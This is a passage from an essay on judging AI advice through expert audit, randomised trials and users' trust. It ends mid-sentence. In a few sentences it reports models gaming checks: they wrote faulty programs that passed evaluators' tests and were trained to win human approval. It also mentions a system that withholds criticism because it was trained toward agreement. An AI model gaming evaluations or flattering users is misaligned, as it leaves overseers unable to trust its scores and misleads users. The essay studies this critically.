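Graders judge only the text of an answer, and one that earns full marks may still do no good if the user misunderstands it, as happened in trials with members of the public. The questions graders see are also usually better than those the system will get in practice. GDPval's tasks, for example, came with all the necessary background. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse, largely because it struggled to work out the missing context. A system faces the same problem when a man asks about a job abroad and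 forgets to mention his parents.

Even with the full story, a career coach and a family therapist might reach opposite judgments of the recommendation, each partly reflecting their own values. They could still agree on whether the system had asked about his partner's job, described both options fairly and stated its assumptions. For advice like this, experts can reasonably grade how the system reached its recommendation and let him judge the recommendation itself.

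Experts may also mark down correct advice because it departs from current practice. In 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued in the *Lancet* that a bacterium was probably an important cause of stomach ulcers, which most doctors then blamed on acid and stress. A specialist grading an answer that year would probably have called a recommendation of antibiotics a serious error. Ten years later, an expert panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who carried the bacterium. Some researchers recommend basing rubrics on official guidelines to reduce disagreement, but this might make the problem worse because guidelines take time to change.

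Specialists who audit advice have good reason to reject what contradicts established practice, since most of it is wrong and approving it without scrutiny would do far more harm than good. This reason weakens as the system becomes more knowledgeable than the specialist, because more of its departures from established practice will then be improvements.

### When the system knows more than its auditors

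AI systems already write better answers than doctors do, at least by doctors' own criteria. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that on the original HealthBench, doctors could improve the answers of models from September 2024 by editing them. By April 2025, the unedited answers of OpenAI's newest models outscored those of doctors. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that one group of doctors answered typical health questions and a separate panel compared their answers with those of OpenAI's models. The panel preferred the answers of GPT-5.5 Instant, the model then available to free users, and found that it missed fewer warning signs than the doctors.

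Doctors don't normally answer patients in long written messages, so these comparisons probably understate how well doctors advise people in person. The scores also don't show that the models have knowledge doctors lack. Doctors wrote the criteria, so a model can beat an individual doctor by including more of what doctors collectively consider important. The rubric would give no credit for a sound point that no doctor had thought of.

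An audit of a system that knows more than its auditor could be badly misleading. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions and is right 95% of the time, its auditor is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right (0.95 × 0.90) or both are wrong (0.05 × 0.10), so the auditor gives the system a score of 86%. The system is right in about two-thirds of their disagreements. A second system that shared all of the auditor's beliefs, including the mistaken ones, would score 100% although it was right only 90% of the time. A developer who trained systems to raise this score would be training them to imitate the auditor.

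Real experts can recognise much that they couldn't have produced, because they don't have to grade an answer by comparing it with their own opinion. A doctor who would never have thought of a rare diagnosis can still check whether it fits the test results, whether the dose is right for the patient's weight and whether the cited trial exists. Professionals took 404 minutes on average to complete a GDPval task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. But expert graders agreed with each other most about the weakest models, whose work was easiest to distinguish from a human's, so grading is likely to get harder as systems improve.

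Auditors can respond by asking the system for the grounds for its conclusion and checking those, instead of checking whether the conclusion matches their own. This works best in mathematics. In its announcement of Astra, OpenAI says that the model helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, where the best earlier result was 240. A mathematician who could not have found the proof can still confirm that it is valid by checking each step.

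Medical evidence is rarely so complete. A doctor may confirm that a study says what the system claims but not know about three others that found the opposite. The system's judgement may also rest on patterns across so many cases that it can't present them in a form anyone could check. And evidence can be selected to persuade, as Wen and colleagues found when models learned to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' tests. Auditors can guard against some of these problems by searching for contrary studies themselves, by planting known errors to see how many they miss, or by having a second AI system argue against the first.

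To judge the antibiotic recommendation by the evidence, the ulcer specialist in 1984 would have had to put aside what the textbooks said about acid and ask whether the bacterium was present in patients with ulcers and absent in healthy people. If so, the specialist would have had enough reason to take the recommendation seriously, but not to adopt it. Before adopting it, the specialist would have needed to know whether ulcers stayed healed in patients who took antibiotics.

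## Good advice as advice that improves outcomes

Experts who grade an answer are predicting what it would do for the user. Researchers can also give the advice to people and measure what it does. On the outcome standard, advice is good to the extent that those who receive it fare better than they would have without it. Statisticians write this as an average difference:

E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

Y is the result that matters, such as whether a patient has recovered after two weeks (1 if she has, 0 if she hasn't). Y(1) is the result a person would have with the advice, and Y(0) is the result the same person would have without it. E is the expected value, here the average over everyone who might receive the advice. If 75 people in 100 would recover with the advice and 70 would recover without it, the average difference is 0.05, or five extra recoveries per hundred people.

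Nobody can observe both a person's outcome with the advice, Y(1), and her outcome without it, Y(0), because she either gets the advice or doesn't. Researchers therefore use randomised trials, in which they choose at random who receives the advice. If the groups are large, they will be similar on average in age, health and common sense, so the outcomes of the group without the advice show roughly how the other group would have fared without it.

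Y(0), the outcome without the AI system's advice, depends on what the person does instead. She may search the web, ask her sister or see a doctor, and the same AI answer could be better than her sister's guess but worse than the doctor's advice.

### Good decisions and lucky ones

A good decision is the best choice given what the person could have known at the time, whether or not it turns out well. If a treatment helps nine patients in ten and harms the tenth, the tenth patient may still have been right to take it. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey reported that participants judged the same decision, made on the same information, more favorably when they heard that it had ended well.

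Bad advice can also do no damage. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) summarises a study of AI decision support in sixteen Kenyan clinics, where the system made harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters. Clinicians adopted them at least partly in 59% of those cases, but follow-up found no patient who suffered as a result. Judging each recommendation by its own result would therefore have meant approving all of them. The outcome standard avoids this mistake only because it averages over many people, so good and bad luck roughly cancel out.

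### How many results a user would need

Suppose that 70% of people get a good result when they decide for themselves and 75% do when they follow a system's advice. To detect this difference reliably, researchers need about 1,250 people in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ (0.75 − 0.70)² ≈ 1,250

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the advice made no difference, one trial in twenty would still show a statistically significant difference by chance. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so if the five-point difference is real, four trials in five will detect it. The second bracket measures how much individual results vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many people.

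A user who asks twenty questions a year with important and clear results would need more than sixty years to collect 1,250 such results, and she would also need 1,250 from decisions she made alone. After twenty questions, an adviser who is right 70% of the time still has a better than 40% chance of doing at least as well as one who is right 75% of the time.

Experience is more useful for spotting a terrible adviser. By the same formula, about a dozen results on each side are enough to tell a 90% success rate from a 40% one. This works only if she can see the results, and she often can't, as the bupropion case shows.

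A striking success is even less informative. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer in Nairobi who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and credits an AI tool with helping her recognise a possible heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. She says that on any other day the child would have gone home. She may well be right, but we can't tell from one case how often the tool helps or misleads her colleagues.

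### Trials with members of the public

Bean and colleagues (2026), at Oxford, studied 1,298 laypeople who worked through medical scenarios, some with help from one of three language models. According to the summary in *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT*, those with a model were no better than the control group at deciding what kind of care to seek, and were worse at identifying the relevant conditions. The models had done well on the same kind of task when tested alone. The patients were fictional, so participants had less reason to ask careful questions than people with real symptoms would.

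Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, studied advice more like the man's. Most of their representative British sample of 2,302 people discussed their health, career or relationships for 20 minutes with a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the advised participants said they had followed the advice, but their well-being was no better than the control group's. The difference was −0.02 on a combined score, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04. Immediately after the conversation, the advised participants had felt slightly worse than the control group.

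Participants who followed the advice improved more than those who ignored it, but people in the control group who followed suggestions about their hobbies improved at least as much. Without that control group, the advice would have looked successful. People who act on suggestions may be more ready to change something in their lives, or more inclined to report that things have gone well.

These results are limited evidence about the man's decision. Three weeks is a short time in a career, and a sound decision that was painful at first would lower well-being scores. The trial also compared advice about a problem to a pleasant conversation that included suggestions, which 59.5% of the control group said they had followed.

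In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) measured how AI business advice affected the revenues and profits of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. Half of them could consult an adviser built on GPT-4 over WhatsApp in a trial that ran from May to November 2023, as the researchers explain in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*. They detected no average effect. In a later version of the paper, Otis and colleagues report that businesses that had been performing well gained just over 15%, while those that had been performing badly did about 8% worse.

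*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that required practical skill as well as knowledge. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on biology tasks. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Four of those 77 completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet.

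With so few successes, the trial could have missed a large effect. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that success on a typical task was 1.4 times as likely with a model (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). Between the second week and the last, participants with models came to think less of the help they were getting, while those without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

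### Trials in clinics

Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic chain, has produced the largest body of evidence. Clinical officers, who train for three years and are not doctors, see most of its patients. Penda's AI Consult tool, which used GPT-4o in these studies, reads the officers' notes as they type and shows a green, yellow or red signal with suggestions. The person taking the advice therefore knows much more than a patient would.

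*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Independent doctors who read a sample of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers who had it. Every officer with the tool who answered a survey said it had improved the care they gave. But when Penda called patients eight days later, 3.8% of those whose officers had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Penda failed to reach about 60% of the patients. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

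In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report a later, larger trial that measured patients' health. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They counted treatment failures within 14 days, including missed diagnoses, emergency care and return visits for unresolved symptoms. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

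After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. In absolute terms, the range was from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, which now looks optimistic. The tool could still prevent a few failures per thousand patients, which would be worthwhile at a cost of four US cents per patient.

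Experts preferred the AI group's notes, as in the earlier study, and were more likely to consider that group's diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. Patients were equally satisfied in both groups.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of different ways of judging the same advice. Health workers at two clinics in Nigeria examined each patient, wrote a care plan, and revised it after reading a language model's feedback. A doctor at the clinic independently examined and treated the same patient, and later assessed the original and revised plans without being told which was which. Academic doctors also assessed the written plans for 59 patients, and the researchers arranged laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia.

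| Source of the judgement | Effect of the model's feedback |
|---|---|
| Health workers who received it | They said it helped them provide better care in 95% of encounters |
| Academic doctors reading notes for 59 patients | Share of plans with an error fell by about 16 percentage points |
| Clinic doctors who had examined the same 59 patients | Share with an error fell by about 4 points, which was not statistically significant |
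| Laboratory tests | Fewer unnecessary malaria tests, more unnecessary tests for the other two conditions, and no significant change in missed cases |

Across the main sample, the clinic doctors found an error in 64% of the original plans and in about 63% of the revised ones, so there were many errors the model could have helped correct. The academics may still have been right about some patients. The two groups seem to have disagreed mainly about people with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the academics expected more benefit than the clinic doctors did from the extra treatment the model recommended. The academics may have known more about long-term risks, or the clinic doctors may have known better which patients would keep taking the tablets. The laboratory results can't settle this, because they covered other conditions and no patient's treatment depended on the model.

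Trials are slow compared with AI development, and the models in these trials all date from mid-2025 or earlier. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) reports a more recent trial, which ran in the United States from November 2025 to May 2026. It tested whether a structured AI assistant prepared patients for an appointment better than a chatbot with minimal instructions. This design can show which of the two AI tools is better, but not whether patients benefit from using one at all.

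### Between a correct answer and a better result

A model that answers well in tests may do little for its users, because the benefit also depends on what users tell it and whether they understand and follow its answer. Suppose 80% of users tell the system what it needs to know, it then answers correctly 95% of the time, 85% of users understand the answer, and 75% of those follow it. Only 48% of users then act on a correct answer that they have understood (0.80 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.75). Some of them would have done the right thing anyway, so the improvement over no advice is smaller than that.

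Users often leave out information the system needs. Bean and colleagues identified incomplete exchange of information as one reason why good models didn't help people more. In Nigeria, when Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms that doctors had recorded, its feedback improved, but the improvement closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'.

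A complete record does not guarantee good advice either. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) tested AI reviews of medicines on real patient data from British general practice. Most failures came from poor reasoning about the patient's situation, such as applying a standard guideline without adjusting it for that person, and relatively few from not knowing enough about the medicines. A model may know that bupropion can cause seizures and still mishandle the case of a woman who has had one.

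Bean and colleagues also found that people struggled to use the models' suggestions. For example, a model may list three possible conditions, with the dangerous one last, and the user may remember the first because it sounds like what her neighbour had.

The user also has to act on the advice. When Penda introduced AI Consult, officers left at least one red alert unresolved in 35 to 40% of visits, about the same share as among colleagues who couldn't see the alerts. Managers then coached the officers and told them how they compared with their peers, and the share fell to 20%. Korom and colleagues report that the tool reduced treatment errors by 4% in the first month and by 13% in the following period. The model stayed the same throughout, but Penda also made the tool faster and adjusted its alerts during the first month.

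But following more advice helps only if users can tell which advice to follow. The health workers in Nigeria adopted about a third of the model's recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's. Otis and colleagues found that strong and weak businesses asked similar questions and received similar advice. They attributed the difference in results to which suggestions the owners chose and how they carried them out. In the British study of personal advice, more than 60% of participants followed even the highest-stakes advice.

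Correct advice sometimes makes no difference even when the user follows it. Treatment succeeded for about 98% of Penda's patients with or without the tool, so even perfect advice could have helped only the remaining 2%.

### Late results, chosen results and averages

A developer who learns in 2026 that a 2024 model did not help people can't be sure whether the same is true of its current model. The newer model may give better answers, but the trials suggest that much of the benefit is lost after the model answers, and greater accuracy may do little to prevent that. Results about how people ask, understand and act are therefore likely to stay useful longer than results about a particular model's accuracy.

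Someone also has to choose the outcome, Y. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains that in clinical trials, some outcomes are easier to attribute to the AI system, while deaths matter more but have many other causes. Deaths are also rare. About 0.4% of the control patients in the Penda trial died or were hospitalized, and by the formula above, distinguishing that from a rate of 0.3% would take about 55,000 people in each group. Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial of rare events would have needed more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend theirs.

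Choosing Y also involves values. The woman could count her mood, her side effects or her risk of a seizure, and a medicine may improve one and worsen another. The man could count his income or how often he sees his parents. Researchers who use a well-being score have decided for him that feeling good is what matters. The result also affects his partner and parents, who never asked for advice, and a trial that follows only users will miss what happens to them.

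An average can also hide harm to some users. Suppose one system benefits 20 users in 100 and harms 15, while another benefits five and harms none. If the benefits and harms are of equal size, both systems have the same average effect, and a simple trial can't distinguish them because it can't show how the same person would have fared in the other group. Researchers can look for groups that fared differently, as Otis and colleagues did with strong and weak businesses. They can also count serious deteriorations, as Luettgau and colleagues did. Around 6 to 8% of their participants developed signs of depression or anxiety that met a clinical threshold, whether they had discussed a problem or a hobby. The similar rates are reassuring, though the advice could still have harmed some people and protected about as many others.

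A further objection is that people can benefit from advice that wrongs them. A system might falsely tell a smoker that his scan shows early signs of cancer. If he quits and lives ten years longer, the outcome standard seems to count the lie as excellent advice. A defender could reply that being deceived is itself a bad outcome, or that the smoker will stop trusting true warnings once he finds out. The second reply works only if he finds out. The first seems right to me ethically, but it means the outcome standard has to include his objection to being lied to, however healthy he is.

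### The three standards on the same cases

For the conference schedule, the choice of standard hardly matters. If there are no clashes, an experienced planner will approve the schedule, the conference will run smoothly, and the organiser will be pleased afterwards. She should still check the schedule beforehand, because it will be too late to change it once she has the results.

The woman's approval is the weakest evidence that the advice is good, since she may approve of an answer that leaves out the risk of seizures. A trial that followed thousands of women like her might not reveal the omission either, because seizures are rare. A pharmacist could spot it right away, but the pharmacist knows that bupropion can cause seizures because researchers have recorded what happened to patients who took it. Expert audit therefore often applies what people have learned from earlier outcomes, and it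 is most reliable where those outcomes are well documented.

The man can use outcomes to rule out some bad advice. If a system encourages everyone to go, and most of those who follow its advice come home miserable within a year, its advice is bad. But he can't learn from outcomes or experts how to weigh a better job against his father's last years, so he has to make that part of the judgement himself.

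A developer choosing between two versions of a system can't wait years for a trial. One proposal is to use endorsement and expert audit as early indicators, once researchers have validated them against outcomes. Skipping that validation can do harm. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because those heartbeats predicted sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then found that two of the drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but patients who took them died more than twice as often as those who took a placebo.

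To validate an audit, researchers could run trials of several versions of an advice system and check whether the versions with higher audit scores produce better results. A correlation between answer ratings and results among users of one version isn't enough, because people with simple problems may both receive better answers and recover sooner, even if the answers had no effect.

On present evidence, users' immediate approval is a poor indicator of whether advice improves outcomes. The health workers in Nigeria approved of the feedback almost every time, but the doctors who had examined their patients saw little improvement. Retrospective audit of notes also looks doubtful, although the Penda trial was too small to rule out the possibility that better notes benefit patients. Assessment by someone who has seen the patient seems more promising because the assessor can notice what the notes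 leave out, but it costs far more.

A validated audit may also stop predicting outcomes well once a developer trains a system to score highly on it, and researchers would then have to repeat the trials with the newly trained system. Human approval became less informative in this way when Wen and colleagues trained models to win it.

To validate personal advice, researchers would first need an outcome to measure. They could ask people like the man to write down, before consulting the system, what they hope for and what they would most regret, and compare these answers with their lives three years later. People's standards may change in that time, but the advice won't have influenced the ones they wrote down.

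## When trust is warranted and how far to defer

Audits and trials can establish how good a system's advice is on average, but most users have read none of them and still have to decide whether to follow a particular answer. Whether a user is entitled to trust that answer depends on where her trust comes from. If she does trust it, she also has to decide how much weight to give her own opinion when the two conflict.

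### Trust that depends on the system's ability

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that people always trust an AI system to keep a particular contract, meaning any behaviour they count on, written down or not. The woman taking sertraline might trust a system to describe side effects correctly but not to keep her questions private. Contracts also depend on context. For example, a system may describe common medicines well but rare ones poorly.

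A user trusts a system to keep a contract if she believes it can and accepts the risk that it won't. Someone who quizzes a chatbot on capital cities she already knows isn't trusting it, because nothing happens to her if it is wrong. The system is trustworthy if it can keep the contract, and her trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it.

Trusting a system to be correct doesn't require high accuracy overall. Jacovi and colleagues describe a credit-scoring model that is right only half the time overall but is more accurate for some groups of applicants than for others. Once a loan officer learns which groups these are, she can anticipate when the model will be right and trust it in those cases.

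Researchers can test whether trust is warranted by measuring it, changing the system's ability, and measuring it again. They might handicap the system or replace it with one that is always right. If trust stays the same, something other than ability is causing it. An attractive interface is a typical cause. Developers with large budgets tend to build both better interfaces and better models, but a user who trusts a system because of its interface would keep trusting it if the model got worse.

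The experiments by Jones and colleagues came close to this test. Participants' trust depended on the model's ability only when they learned the correct answers after each conversation.

The definition is somewhat too loose because it counts any change in trust. A user would pass the test if she trusted a system *less* after it improved, perhaps because its answers now contained more qualifications. Almost everyone would also pass, because they would stop trusting a system that began to produce gibberish. It is more useful to ask how small a loss of ability would reduce a user's trust, and how soon. A user who would notice a fall in accuracy from 95% to 30%, but not one from 95% to 80%, has little protection against the failures she is most likely to meet.

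She doesn't have to notice the change herself. Suppose her health service recommends only systems that pass regular independent audits, and she uses whichever one it recommends. If the system got worse, it would fail its next audit, the service would drop it, and she would switch. Her trust is warranted even though she has never checked an answer, much as Hardwig's layperson can have good reasons for believing an expert whose evidence she can't follow. But she would keep trusting the worse system until that audit.

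### A user who believes every fluent answer

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla use a system that answers 95% of their questions correctly. Anna believes anything that is well written. Ben checks a few answers every month but is a pessimist. Carla follows independent audits. The developer then replaces the model with a cheaper one that writes just as well but is right only 60% of the time.

| User | Share of answers she or he expects to be right, before | After the change |
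|---|---|---|
| Anna | 95% | 95% |
| Ben | 80% | 45% |
| Carla | 95% | 60% |

Before the change, Anna's trust matched the system's accuracy as closely as Carla's did, and it served her well. It was still unwarranted, because it did not depend on that accuracy. Jacovi and colleagues accept that a trustworthy system can attract unwarranted trust, and that the user may never suffer for it. Anna's trust stops serving her well when the model changes, or when she asks about a subject on which it was always weak.

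Ben's trust is warranted, since it falls when the system gets worse, but it is too low both before and after. Calibrated trust matches the system's actual ability, and researchers often confuse it with warranted trust. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) examined 65 papers and found conflicting definitions. Mehrotra and colleagues call trust appropriate when it equals the system's trustworthiness, and reserve "calibrated" for trust that has reached this level through correction over time. They also point out that appropriate trust need not be warranted. For example, a shopper may trust a website because it looks polished, and the website may happen to be trustworthy.

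Reliance is different again. It means acting on advice, whatever one feels about its source. A nurse whose employer makes her follow a system's dosing instructions relies on the system even if she thinks it is dangerous. The man with the job offer may fully trust the advice to go but stay home because he can't face telling his parents. Experiments that count how often people follow advice measure reliance, and researchers have to infer trust from it.

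A user's evidence can also be good but misleading. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) calls trust justified when the user's evidence gives her good reason to think the system is trustworthy. If Carla had read a convincing forged audit instead of a real one, her trust would have been justified in this sense but not warranted.

Manzini and colleagues also argue that competence is not enough, and that a user needs reason to think the interests of the assistant and its developer fit with hers. This fills a gap in the definition by Jacovi and colleagues, who count a system as trustworthy if it is *capable* of keeping the contract. A system may be able to tell the man that his plan is unwise and still not do so, because its training rewarded agreement. To be trustworthy as an adviser, a system should also tend to use its ability on the user's behalf.

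### Wrong advice about films

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, preprint, July 2026) shows how readily people accept advice from a system that is almost always wrong. The researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could decline to answer any question, and some could consult the language model Step 3.5 Flash.

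The researchers chose these questions because Step 3.5 Flash fails on them, so the results don't measure how often AI advice is wrong in ordinary use. Few texts mention the details needed to answer the questions, so a model that learned mainly from text is likely to make something up, and Step 3.5 Flash got almost every answer wrong. Three more capable models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others.

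In the first experiment, participants without the AI system withheld an answer 36% of the time, and those who could consult it 6% of the time. In a replication, the rates were 44% and 3%. In the pooled data from conditions that did not pay for accuracy, participants without the system answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and those with it 9.2%. Only one experiment measured confidence. When no money was at stake, confidence was 29.6 on a 100-point scale without the system and 75.9 with it.

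Participants with the AI system answered more questions but got fewer right. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that some people must therefore have given up answers they knew or could have worked out.

In three of the experiments, some participants also gained ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost anything for declining. The second of these, with 843 people, reminded participants of the rule before every question.

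| | Withheld, no AI | Withheld, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Ten cents per question | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |

Under this rule, an answer is worth giving only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. Participants with the AI system were right on 16% of the questions and wrong on about 76%, so they lost an average of 36 cents over the six questions. Those without it lost about 3 cents. With money at stake, people were more careful and consulted the system on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI access makes people less willing, but not less able, to use their own judgement.

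In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines, and the results were much the same. With no money at stake, participants withheld 1% of their answers when they saw the advice and 35% when they didn't.

People usually give too little weight to advice from other people. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research in which people moved only about a third of the way from their own estimate towards the adviser's. Capraro told IBM Think that his participants seemed to be "outsourcing the judgment altogether" instead of taking a second opinion.

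The experiments don't establish that the participants' trust was unwarranted. Everyone who consulted the system got bad advice, so we can't tell whether they would have trusted a better system more. Nobody found out during the task which answers were wrong. Many participants had probably used AI systems that were usually right, and mistakenly carried trust that was reasonable elsewhere into a different context. Someone who knew that language models learn largely from text might have wondered how this one could give the right colour for a turtle. The experiments also covered only one kind of question, with small sums at stake, and did not record whether participants looked anything up.

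Experienced users who see the results of their decisions do much better. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI systems whose accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%. The players initially knew nothing about the systems except their nicknames. In one part of the game, a system could answer on its own, and its team could silence it if it kept making mistakes. A system's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether its team would silence it, so the players' reliance did depend on the systems' ability. But in 73% of cases they silenced a system later than ideal, and by then it might already have lost them points.

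In another part, the players agreed on their own answer before seeing suggestions from two AI systems. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. An AI system picked at random from the two was right 59.4% of the time. Teams that started with a correct answer almost always kept it.

Unlike the film participants, these players were experts, committed to an answer first, saw two suggestions instead of one, and learned from their mistakes over many rounds. The study can't show which of these differences mattered most, though the results of Jones and colleagues suggest that feedback was important.

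### The track-record argument

Suppose the user has good grounds, perhaps from a system's track record, for thinking that the system is much more reliable than she is. Philosophers call such a source an epistemic authority for her, meaning a person or thing much better placed than she is to know the truth in some domain.

Linda Zagzebski argued in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that an authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons rather than be added to them. She took this idea, called preemption, from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. In Raz's example, two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator are supposed to act on the decision rather than weigh it against their original arguments.

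Zagzebski wanted to defend belief on authority against the modern assumption that each person is the final authority over herself. Her strategy, she explains in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski, 2014), was to show that even people who value autonomy can accept such belief. Her authorities need not be human. According to the review of *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she allows that an object or even a strategy can stand in for a person's own attempt to find the truth. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) thinks that some AI systems could qualify because authority depends on reliability rather than on having beliefs.

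The main argument for preemption, which Lange traces to Raz and Zagzebski, is that if a source is right more often than you are, you will get the most true beliefs by adopting its answers. Whenever you override it with your own opinion, you risk replacing a better answer with a worse one.

Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. A user who accepts every answer will also get 90 right. If she reverses 20 answers chosen at random, she will lose about 18 correct answers and gain about two, which leaves her with about 74. If she instead reverses ten answers, six of which were wrong, she gains six and loses four, and ends up with 92.

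If she reverses *n* answers and a share *q* of them were wrong, her total is

90 + *n*(2*q* − 1)

Reversing answers therefore helps her only if more than half of the reversed answers were wrong. One answer in ten is wrong overall, so she has to find a group in which mistakes are more than five times as common. If the system were right on 98 questions, mistakes would have to be more than 25 times as common, and she could gain at most two correct answers.

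Even a user who is good at spotting mistakes can lose accuracy by overriding an AI. Suppose the AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right, and the user suspects six of the ten wrong answers and only nine of the 90 right ones. If she reverses all 15, she corrects six answers but spoils nine, which leaves 87 right. Improving on the AI is harder still when questions have more than two possible answers, because she has to find the right answer as well as reject the wrong one.

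Her suspicions are still useful if she can do something other than accept or reverse an answer. The 15 suspicious answers include six of the system's ten mistakes, so they are the ones worth checking with a pharmacist or looking up. If a wrong answer would do much more harm than a delay, she should hold off acting on them even though most are right. The film participants with AI access rarely took this option.

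### Whether her own opinion should still count

Track records support following the system's recommendations, but they don't show that the user's own opinion is worthless. Suppose the system is right 90% of the time, the user is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Over 100 questions, they will agree on about 58, and the shared answer will be right on 54 of those, or 93%. They will disagree on the other 42, and the system will be right on 36 of those, or 86%.

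She should therefore give the system's answer every time, as she would under preemption. But she should be more confident in it when she had reached the same answer on her own. Under preemption, she would ignore this difference, which could change her decision about something she would do only if she were at least 90% sure.

A defender can reply that the user's reasons are rarely independent of the authority's. If she thinks a medicine is safe because she read it in the package leaflet, the system has almost certainly taken the same information into account, and she would be counting it twice. This is often true, so her agreement should add less confidence than the calculation suggests, but it gives her no reason to ignore an opinion she reached from different evidence.

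Some philosophers accept preemption but reject the argument from politics. Keren (2014), in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, thinks that Zagzebski is right about how authorities affect our reasons, but that Raz's justification doesn't carry over to belief. Wright (2016), in *Epistemic Authority, Epistemic Preemption, and the Intellectual Virtues*, also denies that Raz's arguments extend to belief. One difference is that a government can create a reason to drive on the left by telling everyone to do so, whereas a doctor who says that a lump is harmless doesn't make it harmless.

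Lange collects three objections to preemption itself and argues that AI systems make each one stronger. The simplest is that authorities are fallible and may not know everything the user knows. People may assume that a system with an impressive record has already considered whatever they could add, and so not mention it.

Another objection is that preemption could trap people who trust the wrong authority. A cult member who replaces all her own reasons with her leader's word seems to have no reasons left to question him. Preemptionists can answer that she should set aside her reasons about the subject but keep her reasons for and against trusting the leader. This answer works if she learns that he faked his qualifications, but it works less well if her only evidence against him is that what he says is absurd. If a chatbot told a user to clean her bathroom by mixing bleach and ammonia, she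 ought to use what she knows about chemistry to conclude that something was wrong with the chatbot.

Lange thinks this is a greater danger with AI systems because they lack the signs by which people recognise a failing expert, such as hesitation or visible reasoning. That was a fair description of many earlier systems, but current ones often express doubt and show some of their reasoning, though these signs may not help users recognise mistakes.

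The remaining objection is that preemption makes people give up good reasons and get nothing in return. Jäger (2015), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, criticises it as a "Hobbesian approach" to authority, after Hobbes, who wanted citizens to submit to an absolute ruler. Lange's example is a doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an unexplained diagnosis from an AI system. She may be right more often, but she no longer understands why her patient is ill. If the system later turns out to be defective, she has no reasoning of her own to rely on. Over the years, she may also lose the skill to notice the defect.

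The worry about lost skill applies mainly to professionals. A patient who has never been able to read a scan loses no skill by deferring to a system that can. She may also be content with a correct diagnosis she doesn't understand, but a medical student should want to understand it.

### When to withhold deference

Lange's alternative is the total-evidence view. The user should treat an authoritative system's answer as a strong reason and combine it with her own, instead of letting it replace them. In practice, she should defer by default, but withhold or reconsider her deference in any of four conditions:

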